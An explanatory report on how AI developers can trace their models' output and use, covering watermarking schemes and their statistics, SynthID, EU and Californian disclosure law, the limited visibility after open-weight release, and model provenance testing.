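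A watermark is part of the content, whereas provenance metadata is attached to it. For example, an image file can carry a signed record of which program made it and when. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Metadata can be very precise, but it often gets lost by accident and anyone can easily remove it, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*. Text copied from a chat window into an email usually has no metadata to begin with.

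Other detectors look for features that AI output tends to have, such as unusually predictable wording, rather than a planted signal. InfoQ (2026) described a Google service that checks images for odd pixels and noise patterns, and is meant to recognise output from both Google's models and other companies'. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. Even a perfect detector might only show that some AI made an image, which is of limited use to a developer that wants to trace its own model's output.

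A developer could also store everything its model writes and search the archive for a match. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, note that this can work quite well even on heavily reworded text. A match would also identify the account that generated the text. But OpenAI normally deletes API text from its abuse logs within 30 days, and it has no archive of text from customers with zero data retention. To detect a watermark, the developer only has to keep a key, not the text.

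### The green list

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changes the scores slightly:

1. A program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
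2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token in the usual way, and the program makes new lists for the next one.

If δ is 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "regret", which is green this time, or "apologise", which is red, the chance of "regret" rises from 50% to 88%. After "Barack", however, the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, which would fall only to about 99.3% if "Obama" were red. So the watermark rarely forces a strange word into predictable text, but predictable text carries very little of the signal.

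To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model. A person who has never seen the key will pick green tokens at a rate of about γ, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is how far G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

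Suppose the refund letter has 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), γ is 0.5, and 130 tokens are green:

z = (130 − 100)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2

The probability of a score this high by chance is about one in 100,000. If the developer used 4.2 as its threshold and scanned a million letters written by people, it would get about ten false alarms. A scan of a billion would give about 10,000, so a developer searching the whole web would need a higher threshold and would miss more of its own model's text.

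In their test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model continue news articles for 200 tokens. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the continuations contained nearly 160 green tokens on average, and a threshold of 4 detected 98.4% of the texts. The texts it missed were mostly predictable, and often included passages that the model had memorised from human writing.

The false alarm rate is calculated as if each token were a new coin toss, which isn't quite right. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it will be green every time, and a human biography that repeats the name 50 times could look watermarked. Counting each pair of tokens only once removes most of this problem. Part of *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, a doctoral thesis (Fernandez, 2025), covers statistical tests that keep the actual false alarm rate as low as the theoretical one.

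### Why a refund letter is a hard case

The clerk may edit the letter before sending it. If they rewrite the second half, the excess of green tokens falls from 30 to about 15 and z falls to about 2.1, a score that roughly one human letter in 60 would reach. Changes spread across the letter weaken the watermark more, because each token's list depends on the token before it. If the clerk replaced a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs would survive and z would be about 1.1, a score that one human letter in seven would reach.

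A longer text can make up for a weaker signal. If green tokens are more common than chance by a fraction ε, the length needed to reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ)/(γε²).

In the original letter, 65% of the tokens were green instead of 50%, so ε was 0.3 and 200 tokens were enough. Halving ε means the letter has to be four times as long, or 800 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got a similar figure with other settings when they had volunteers rewrite watermarked text to try to remove the watermark. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A refund letter is almost certainly shorter than that, though a student essay might be long enough.

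Watermarks are also harder to detect in text that can be worded in only a few ways, such as a polite refusal to give a refund. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, tested a watermark in which a key supplies the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. For two models that simply continued a text, they could reliably detect the watermark in 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. For a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers vary less, they detected only about 25% of responses, even though the median response was around 100 tokens long and they allowed a false positive rate of 1%, which is much looser than one in 100,000.

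### SynthID

Google's SynthID is the most widely used AI watermark. Google announced it for images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024, according to PPC Land.

The text version draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, without adding anything to the scores, and runs a knockout tournament between them. A key and the preceding tokens determine which token wins each match. Over a long enough text, the chosen tokens score higher under the key than they would by chance, though the model's overall token probabilities barely change.

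*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested SynthID, Google's watermark, on 200-token texts from two open-weight models. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID detected 95–99% of unedited texts, 55–58% after light automated rewriting, and only 7–8% after heavier rewriting. The watermark had little effect on the quality of the writing. SynthID therefore works well on unedited text, but a 1% false positive rate would still mean 10,000 false alarms in a million human texts.

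For images, one neural network makes invisible changes to the finished picture and another checks for them. Because the watermark is added after the picture is complete, it works with any image generator. It can also carry a payload, a short string of bits, which Gowal and colleagues say they adapt to different models, users and kinds of deployment.

Gowal and colleagues at Google compared an external version of their image watermarking system with other published watermarks, using human raters to judge whether the marks were visible. Google's system did best on image quality and on surviving ordinary changes to an image, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. However, Google was testing its own product, and ordinary changes are easier to survive than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the most important attacks difficult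 and expensive.

Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content with SynthID by May 2025. By May 2026, the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. The image and video count passed 180 billion in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also lists Apple as a partner. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, wrote that the detector would work with Apple's models "soon".

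That detector became public on October 7, when Kohli (2026) announced a website where anyone can check images, video and audio (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Text watermarking is less advanced, but OpenAI is preparing an invisible watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026).

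Google probably learns fairly little from the public detector about where its images go. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), Google deletes each upload once it returns the result, keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, and doesn't allow bulk queries. At launch, the detector covered four companies, so finding no watermark doesn't prove that a person made the image. It may have come from another company's model or from an open-weight model run on someone's laptop.

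### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one reason OpenAI is working on ways to mark text. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a way that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market got a few extra months. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that AI was used, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

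If the energy supplier were in the EU, the refund letter would therefore need a machine-readable mark, but the supplier wouldn't have to tell the customer that AI wrote it. Article 50 leaves the choice of marking technique fairly open, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Google signed the code in July, although Massin warned that too many overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse people more.

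California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as Article 50, after a delay from January. It covers image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. Providers must build a hidden disclosure into each file with their name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also let users add a visible label and offer the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to show people the provenance data they find in files. Makers of cameras and other recording devices get their own duties in 2028.

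California restricts what providers may learn from their detection tools. Providers may not keep uploaded files longer than the law's purposes require and, with a narrow exception for feedback, may not collect personal information from the people who use the tool. These rules do much less to help a developer learn where its pictures went than to help someone who has a picture learn where it came from.

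### What a match tells the developer

If the customer types out the refund letter on a consumer forum, and the developer scans the forum and gets a match, the developer learns that its model probably wrote the text. The watermark doesn't identify the software firm, the clerk or the supplier, or show whether the customer was owed the money. The developer would learn more by reading the post, since the customer has probably named the supplier.

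A developer could give each business customer its own key. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of a different watermark, text marked with one key set off the detector for another key about as rarely as unmarked text did. But a developer with 10,000 customers would have to test 10,000 keys on every text. If each key had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, a letter written by a person would have nearly a 10% chance of matching at least one customer's key. A stricter threshold would fix this but require longer texts. Customers also may not want every letter they send to be traceable to them.

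The bigger limitation is that the developer has to find the text before it can check for a watermark. Most business writing stays in private letters, emails and internal documents. Gowal and colleagues expect search engines and social networks to check a growing share of what people post online. Google runs a search engine and YouTube, so it is unusually well placed to do this. A developer without such a platform would depend on other companies to check for its watermark and report what they find.

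Matches can also be wrong for reasons that the statistics don't cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that people can remove, forge or degrade watermarks with relatively simple changes, and that developers use them inconsistently. Someone could forge a company's watermark on a hateful text to embarrass the company. Letting everyone use the detector makes forgery easier to practise, which is one good reason to restrict bulk queries.

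### Putting the watermark in the weights

A developer that hosts its own model controls the program that picks each token, whereas people who download an open-weight model control that program themselves. The developer can supply watermarking code with the weights, but *Can You Finetune Your Binoculars?* (Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can choose not to run it.

Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the weights, so that the model favours certain words without any extra code. One way is to have a watermarked model write a large amount of text, then train a copy to imitate that text. But the copy learns the preference imperfectly, and the detector still tests for the original rule.

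Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, instead trained the watermarking rule together with the model, so that the rule shifted towards patterns the model could learn. Their detector, which uses the final version of the rule, caught 92% of 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The method could also tell three watermarked models apart. Each model's detector flagged at least 90.9% of that model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'.

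The main difficulty is that changes users make to a model after release can weaken its watermark. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked model on maths problems, as an ordinary user might. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 70% of the model's texts after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method caught 43% and 17%. Compressing the model reduced detection much less.

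With a detection rate of 37%, a developer can't tell much about a single text. If 100 of 1,000 texts came from the fine-tuned model, the detector would flag 37 of them, along with 45 of the 900 others. But suppose the developer has 50 articles from one website and good reason to think they share a source. The detector would flag two or three by chance if none came from the model, and 18 or 19 if they all did. The developer could then be fairly confident about whether the website used the model, but not about any one article.

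*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a model by changing only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. It adds an offset that selects from a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far, so a reworded sentence tends to get a similar list. To check a text, the developer runs it through both the released model and a private, unmarked original, and divides the probability the released model gives each token by the probability the original gives it. If the released model gives a token a 25% chance and the original gives it 20%, that token counts slightly in favour of a match. The text's score is the average of the logarithms of these ratios.

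The method detected at least 99% of unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After automated rewriting, it detected 91% of one model's texts and 79% of another's. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a watermarked model on instructions and answers, as people very often do with downloaded models. They could still detect all of its news-style text, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions. The figure for answers is more relevant to a refund letter.

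OpenStamp has two practical limitations. First, unlike with a green list, the developer can't calculate a false alarm rate that holds for every kind of text, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. Second, the original weights must stay secret, because anyone who had both the original and watermarked weights could find the offset by subtraction. It is therefore too late to use OpenStamp on DeepSeek-V3 or any other model whose original weights are already public.

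MarkTune starts from an older method that adds a small amount of random noise to some of the weights and uses that noise as the key. The detector works out how those weights would have to change to make a text more likely, and checks whether that change points in the same direction as the noise. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding it for text with a strong signal and penalising bad writing. Detection rose from 62–79% to 93–98% at a false positive rate of 1%. Unlike OpenStamp's score, MarkTune's has a known distribution for unmarked text, so the developer can set the false positive rate in advance.

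MarkTune's signal also faded during fine-tuning, though Zhao and colleagues could still detect much of it after 1,500 steps. They used different training data and a lighter form of fine-tuning than OpenMarkX did, so this doesn't show that MarkTune lasts longer than OpenMarkX's method. All three groups worked mainly with models of 2 to 8 billion weights, and their results may not carry over to a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

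### Watermarked text as training data

A new model trained on watermarked text may pick up the same slight preference for green tokens. Fernandez calls such models "radioactive" because the text leaves a trace in them that someone with the key can measure.

Xue and colleagues measured how much of a watermark passes to a model trained on watermarked text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text from a watermarked copy of itself, then calculated the chance that a random text from each model would score higher on the watermark test than a random unmarked text. A chance of 0.5 would mean the watermark was undetectable. The chance was 0.99 for the watermarked copy and 0.84 for the model trained on its text.

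A much weaker trace can still be detectable, because the developer can generate more text from the suspect model. Suppose only 51% of the new model's tokens are green instead of 50%. Then ε is 0.02, and by the earlier formula the developer needs about 45,000 tokens to reach a z of 4.2. That is the length of a short book, which most models can write in minutes. But repeated phrases or an unlucky split of common words could also produce such a small difference, so the developer would also have to test unrelated models to check that they score 50%.

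Watermarks could help in disputes over distillation. Anthropic's case against three Chinese companies relied on private account records. If Claude's text had carried a watermark, a neutral expert with the key could have tested the companies' models for traces of it. Fingerprints of the model itself might provide further evidence.

But a trace wouldn't prove that a company had used fraudulent accounts. People post AI answers on the web, and a company that collects web pages for training will pick up some watermarked text by accident. A strong trace might suggest millions of deliberate requests rather than a few stray pages, but mixing the answers with enough other data would also weaken the trace.

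*STAMP Your Content* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who publish datasets. The publisher makes several reworded versions of a dataset, each watermarked with a different key, then releases one and keeps the others private. A model trained on the released version should assign higher probability to that version than to the private ones. The publisher needs the suspect model's token probabilities to check this. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but the company behind a closed model may not reveal them.

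## What can a developer learn after releasing the weights?

Suppose the software firm behind the customer-service app switches to an open-weight model to avoid paying for each request. It downloads the weights to its own servers and connects the app to them. The app still produces refund letters, and the clerk at the energy supplier notices no difference. But the model's developer now has no account, API key or log for the firm, and may not know that the firm exists.

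### Nothing comes back

The program that uses the weights to write a letter runs entirely on the firm's server, without involving the developer's machines. The weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection, so the model works just as well on a computer with no internet access.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on sealed classified networks without dealing with OpenAI. By contrast, Anthropic had a contract and could talk to someone at Palantir when it wanted to know about Claude's use on such networks.

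The program that runs the model may send out data, though not to the model's developer. For example, vLLM, a popular program for serving a model to many users at once, sends anonymous statistics to its maintainers unless the user turns this off. The statistics don't include prompts.

The developer also can't take a release back. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and other people uploaded it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the models that appeared on the site over roughly the following year by their share of downloads. One re-upload came second and another fifth.

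If the developer finds that its model misreads energy bills, it can publish a corrected version, but the firm has to hear about the new version and choose to install it.

### A download is not a use

Hugging Face shows a download count on each model's page, and developers and journalists quote this figure most. A model usually consists of several files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, often a small settings file called config.json. A request counts as a download whether it fetches the whole file or only information about it, such as its size. A program that checks for a new version whenever it starts can therefore add a download each time without fetching the weights again.

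The download count can also be too low, because someone who downloads only the weights and not the settings file may not be counted. This explanation comes from a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, given to a publisher whose counters stayed at zero.

Download counts can be a poor measure of how much people use a model. If a company's testing system downloads a model 50 times a day to check that the company's code still works, it adds 1,500 downloads in 30 days, even though nobody has put the model to use. A software firm that downloads the same model once, copies it to 200 servers and uses it to write letters to a million people adds only one download.

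Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, had the site's internal logs and could correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. With the daily limit, the testing system would count 30 times instead of 1,500, which is still 30 times as many as the firm.

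Even then, download counts for models from before 2023 were far too high, because old automatic software kept loading them. For example, the tests for vLLM automatically downloaded OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. So Longpre and colleagues also made rankings that count only the downloads in a model's first year. These rankings are sensible for studying trends, but they leave out everyone who still uses an older model. A firm that is satisfied with the refund letters its model writes has little reason to switch after 12 months.

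Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the more than 2 million models on its site in spring 2026 had fewer than 200 downloads each. It also reported that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, but this looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who gave that percentage for 2,875 models. They had collected those models by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks.

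A developer can pay to see more than the public does. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily totals for each model that organisations on a paid plan can see. These totals may count the same user many times. An add-on to the most expensive plan provides a log of individual requests. Each line lists the time, the country, the region or city, the name of the requesting software, and a scrambled code in place of the user's name or internet address.

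With this log, a developer could filter out some of the testing systems and notice a sudden rush of downloads from one country. The developer still couldn't tell who downloaded the model or what they did with it. A company that starts a new cloud machine for every test and doesn't log in might also look like dozens of separate visitors.

Many downloads don't appear in the developer's figures, because people often get a model from someone who has repackaged it. Among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the publisher with the largest share of downloads was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 4.6%. If the software firm downloaded a Qwen model converted by lmstudio-community, the download would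 appear in lmstudio-community's statistics and not in Alibaba's.

### Names on a form

A developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users of a gated model must share their username and email address with its developer, who can also ask where they work and what they plan to do with the model. Meta has used forms like this for many of its Llama models.

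Developers mostly don't verify the answers people give when requesting access to a model. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user whom Meta had refused access to an image model gave a university affiliation and promised to use the model only for academic research on robotics. The user may well have been telling the truth, but Meta would have to investigate to find out, and it can't do that for everyone who wants a popular model.

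Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not to organisations. If a programmer at the software firm filled in the form with a personal email address, the developer would have the programmer's name but nothing to identify the firm. Anyone granted access can also give a copy of the weights to a colleague who hasn't filled in the form, or upload it somewhere that doesn't require one.

A list of email addresses is probably the closest thing to a customer list that the developer of an open-weight model will have. If the developer discovers a serious fault, it can write to everyone on the list, and some of them will still be running the model.

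### Declared parents

A derivative can be more informative than a download, since someone has put work into it and may have described what it is for. When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can name the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used such links to draw family trees for 1.86 million models.

Qwen has more than 113,000 derivatives, according to Hugging Face's spring review, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. At one minute per model page, an Alibaba employee would need about a year to read the pages for all 113,000. Alibaba could use a language model to read them instead, much as Anthropic does with conversations, but the model could only summarise what the publishers had written, which is often very little.

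Several studies have measured how little:

- *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models, of which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tested automatically generated lists of what models are made of. The lists usually contained enough to identify a model, but they lacked much of the documentation that would explain it.
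- Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that derivatives also tended to have shorter model cards (the pages that describe each model) than their parents, and that these cards relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Meanwhile, people created about 1.1 million models on the site in 2025, up from about 100,000 in 2022.

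A family tree also contains only the models that people chose to publish. The software firm might fine-tune its model on 5,000 old refund letters and never upload the result, since it has no reason to give its work to competitors. A developer can test whether a model with no declared parent descends from its own, but only after finding that model.

### Licence notices and public code

Popular open-weight models usually come with a licence, and many licences require anyone who passes on the model to include the licence text and a notice of who made it. Llama's recent licences also require products to display "Built with Llama". If everyone complied, a developer could find many of the products that contain its model by searching for these notices.

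Few applications keep the notices that model licences require. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Even when a model came with a proper licence and notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

Licences that restrict how people may use a model are no better for tracing its use. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) examined applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 that declared their own licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence category, so a developer searching by licence would have found only the other seven.

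The researchers found all 321 by searching for code that loads the model by name, and a developer could do the same. In the earlier study, the search found 194,674 projects that mentioned a model. A closer look at the code confirmed that 167,959 of them loaded one, so roughly one in seven would have been a false match. Searching code is probably the best way to learn which products contain a model, but it works only for public code. It would miss the software firm's app, which is private, and even public code doesn't show whether anyone still runs it.

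Many developers place few restrictions on how their models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. That figure excludes the Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, because Alibaba has a usage policy but doesn't mention it on the models' pages or in their licences. The paper adds that even when a court might enforce a policy, the developer often has no practical way to find out that someone has broken it.

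### Hosts, routers and exposed servers

Many developers of open-weight models also run them as a service. DeepSeek can read what people ask in its own chat app, and may reasonably guess that people who run its models themselves ask for similar things. But its logs contain little about users who have a particular reason to download a model, such as a hospital that can't send patients' records to another company or a fraudster who wants to remove the model's safeguards.

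Other companies host open-weight models for customers who don't have the hardware to run them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* noted in 2024 that these hosts can monitor use of the models they run, but not of copies that people download from them. The developer may learn less about use from these hosts than it would if its model were closed. A host that runs a model under a free licence owes the developer no payment, so it doesn't have to report how much customers use the model.

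OpenRouter, a router that passes each request on to one of many hosts, publishes rankings of the models its customers use. These rankings have the advantage of counting the tokens that models process rather than downloads. Longpre and colleagues considered using them but decided against it, because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models that people can't easily get through an API elsewhere.

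Security researchers can also find models by scanning the internet for computers that run them. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but some people configure it to accept requests from anyone on the internet. A scanner can then retrieve a list of the models on that computer. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers exposed this way in 130 countries.

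Scanning the internet for publicly accessible model servers can reveal people who run models on their own equipment, who don't appear in data from hosting companies or routing services. But the scan finds only servers left open to the public, and a competent firm's servers won't be among them. It also shows which models are on a machine, but not whether anyone uses them. A machine may be counted more than once if its internet address changes, and the address usually identifies an internet provider or cloud company, not the owner.

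### Two discoveries by outsiders

Some of the most specific information about how open-weight models are used comes from people with no connection to the developer. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. In a paper published that June, the researchers had named the Llama model they started from and explained that they had fine-tuned it to answer questions on military subjects.

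Meta's rules prohibited military use, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. But Meta couldn't take the model back from anyone who had it. A spokesperson also said that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

The case came to light only because the researchers named the model in their paper, as is customary in academic work. A weapons laboratory that published nothing would have left no such public record. The paper had been public for months, so Meta could have found it too if it had employed someone to read Chinese military research. The paper was good evidence that the tool existed, but not that any soldier had used it.

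The other discovery came from ESET, a Slovak security company. In August 2025 its researchers found ransomware (software that locks people's files and demands payment) on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. They saw from its code that it was written to use OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI couldn't have found this in its own logs, because the software didn't send its requests to OpenAI.

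ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said it might be only a prototype. Researchers at New York University then said they had made it for an academic study and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. ESET had correctly identified the model the ransomware used, but couldn't tell from the file who had written it or whether they planned to attack anyone. ESET also found the file only because someone had uploaded it. If a criminal gang had built the ransomware and used it carefully, analysts might have taken much longer to find it.

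### A developer's own account

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They say that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular case of misuse to its source.

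Tse and colleagues suggest some proxy signals. A developer can look at how people abuse similar models that run behind an API, assuming that people who download models will try the same things. It can also monitor derivatives that people post publicly and exchange incident warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues think these signals can reveal kinds of misuse but still leave gaps in what the developer knows about downstream use.

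If customers of a hosted model start using it to write a new type of scam email, the developer of an open-weight model can expect the same scam from its own users, but it can't tell whether ten people are doing it or ten thousand. The developer can easily find a public derivative advertised as "uncensored", but that doesn't tell it what people ask the derivative. Watermarks in the weights might help the developer recognise the model's text, but fine-tuning weakens them, and the developer would have to find the text first.

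Because a developer can see so little after release, the framework recommends doing most of the work beforehand. Developers should test what a skilled team could get a model to do with further training, as well as how it behaves as released. The framework also treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since the developer of a closed model can still watch its users and cut them off. Similarly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling others about the risks.

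Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, saying that people could use it for harm as well as good. Security partners vetted by Z.AI first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

While a model is available only through an API, its developer can see real requests and can still withhold the weights. This is useful, and the only downside for the public is a delay. But the people a developer worries about most have good reason to avoid the API, because a criminal who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them. The framework doesn't describe what Z.AI learned at each stage or whether anything it learned changed the release.

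### Does the loss of sight matter?

Critics of open release argue that a developer can't remedy misuse it can't see. When Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, it banned the accounts and warned the organisations under attack. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no accounts to ban and wouldn't have known whom to warn. The victims might still have noticed the break-ins on their own.

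Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developers can't switch off the modified versions, so the police, charities and the sites where people share those versions have to deal with the misuse.

Defenders answer that the developer is often the wrong party to monitor use. Buytaert (2026), who founded the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. In Buytaert's view, a model's developer is responsible for testing and for the decision to release. The company that builds a product with the model is responsible for what the model can access, which actions need a person's approval, and what the product records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

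This works well for the refund letters. The software firm can keep logs, and the energy supplier can have someone check each refusal against the bill. Both can spot errors in the letters much more easily than a model developer in another country, and customers can complain directly to the supplier.

Holding the person in control responsible works less well when that person is the one causing harm. A fraudster who runs a model on a laptop is responsible for the fraud, but someone still has to find the fraudster, and no one else has any records. Buytaert's comparison with Drupal also leaves out update checks. The Drupal project isn't to blame if someone builds a fraudulent website with it, but it does have to warn site owners about security holes. Drupal sites normally check the project's servers for updates, so site owners get the warnings and the project gets a rough count of the sites in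 use. A downloaded model doesn't check for updates unless someone builds that into the software around it.

The two sides partly agree. Buytaert accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible, and would let a government block a release that made mass-casualty harm much easier, provided that blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but thought one would eventually appear. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

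Defenders also point out that outsiders can examine an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues note that researchers can check the developer's claims, look for biases, and attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. With a closed model, they mostly have to trust the developer or test the model through an API. But researchers who examine a model learn what it can do, and still don't know what the software firm's customers are doing with their copies.

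The defenders' last argument is that closed developers don't see much real use either. Tse and colleagues concede this, though they also describe what open developers lose. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude on classified networks, and a developer with a complete log of the clerk's request still wouldn't know whether the customer was owed a refund. But if a newspaper revealed that hundreds of the letters were wrong, the developer of a closed model could look for the account behind them, read any requests it still had, and contact the software firm that afternoon, whereas the developer of an open-weight model could publish a warning and hope the firm read it.

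## Can a developer show that another model was built from its own?

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2. In its launch post, Cursor described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and didn't mention that it was built on another company's model. A developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's API requests through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and lets its owner read it. One request contained a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

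Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quoted a Cursor vice president as saying that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

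Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, describes how Cursor compared several possible base models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code, then trained it on realistic programming tasks by rewarding good solutions.

Fynn's evidence was a leftover label. Cursor could easily have renamed it, and outsiders would then have had to examine the model itself for evidence. The parent models declared on Hugging Face are weak evidence for the same reason, since a publisher can omit the parent or name the wrong one.

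### What the tester can reach

Suppose the software firm behind the customer-service app has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its old refund letters, and the original model's developer suspects this. If the firm has published its weights, the developer can compare them directly with those of the original model. If the firm offers an API, the developer can send prompts and study the answers. Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave each token, which helps a lot. If the developer has only a few letters that customers posted online, it must work from the text alone.

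Composer 2 is in the middle group, because people can use it only through Cursor. Weights generally provide the best evidence and text the worst. With any of this evidence, the main difficulty is that two models can resemble each other when neither was built from the other, since they may have the same design or have learned from many of the same web pages.

### Matching answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little. A derivative should therefore often pick the same next token as its parent. Their test works like this:

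1. The tester draws many short random prompts, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way.
2. The tester sends each prompt to the suspect model and the suspected parent, and records the first token of each answer.
3. The tester calculates the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
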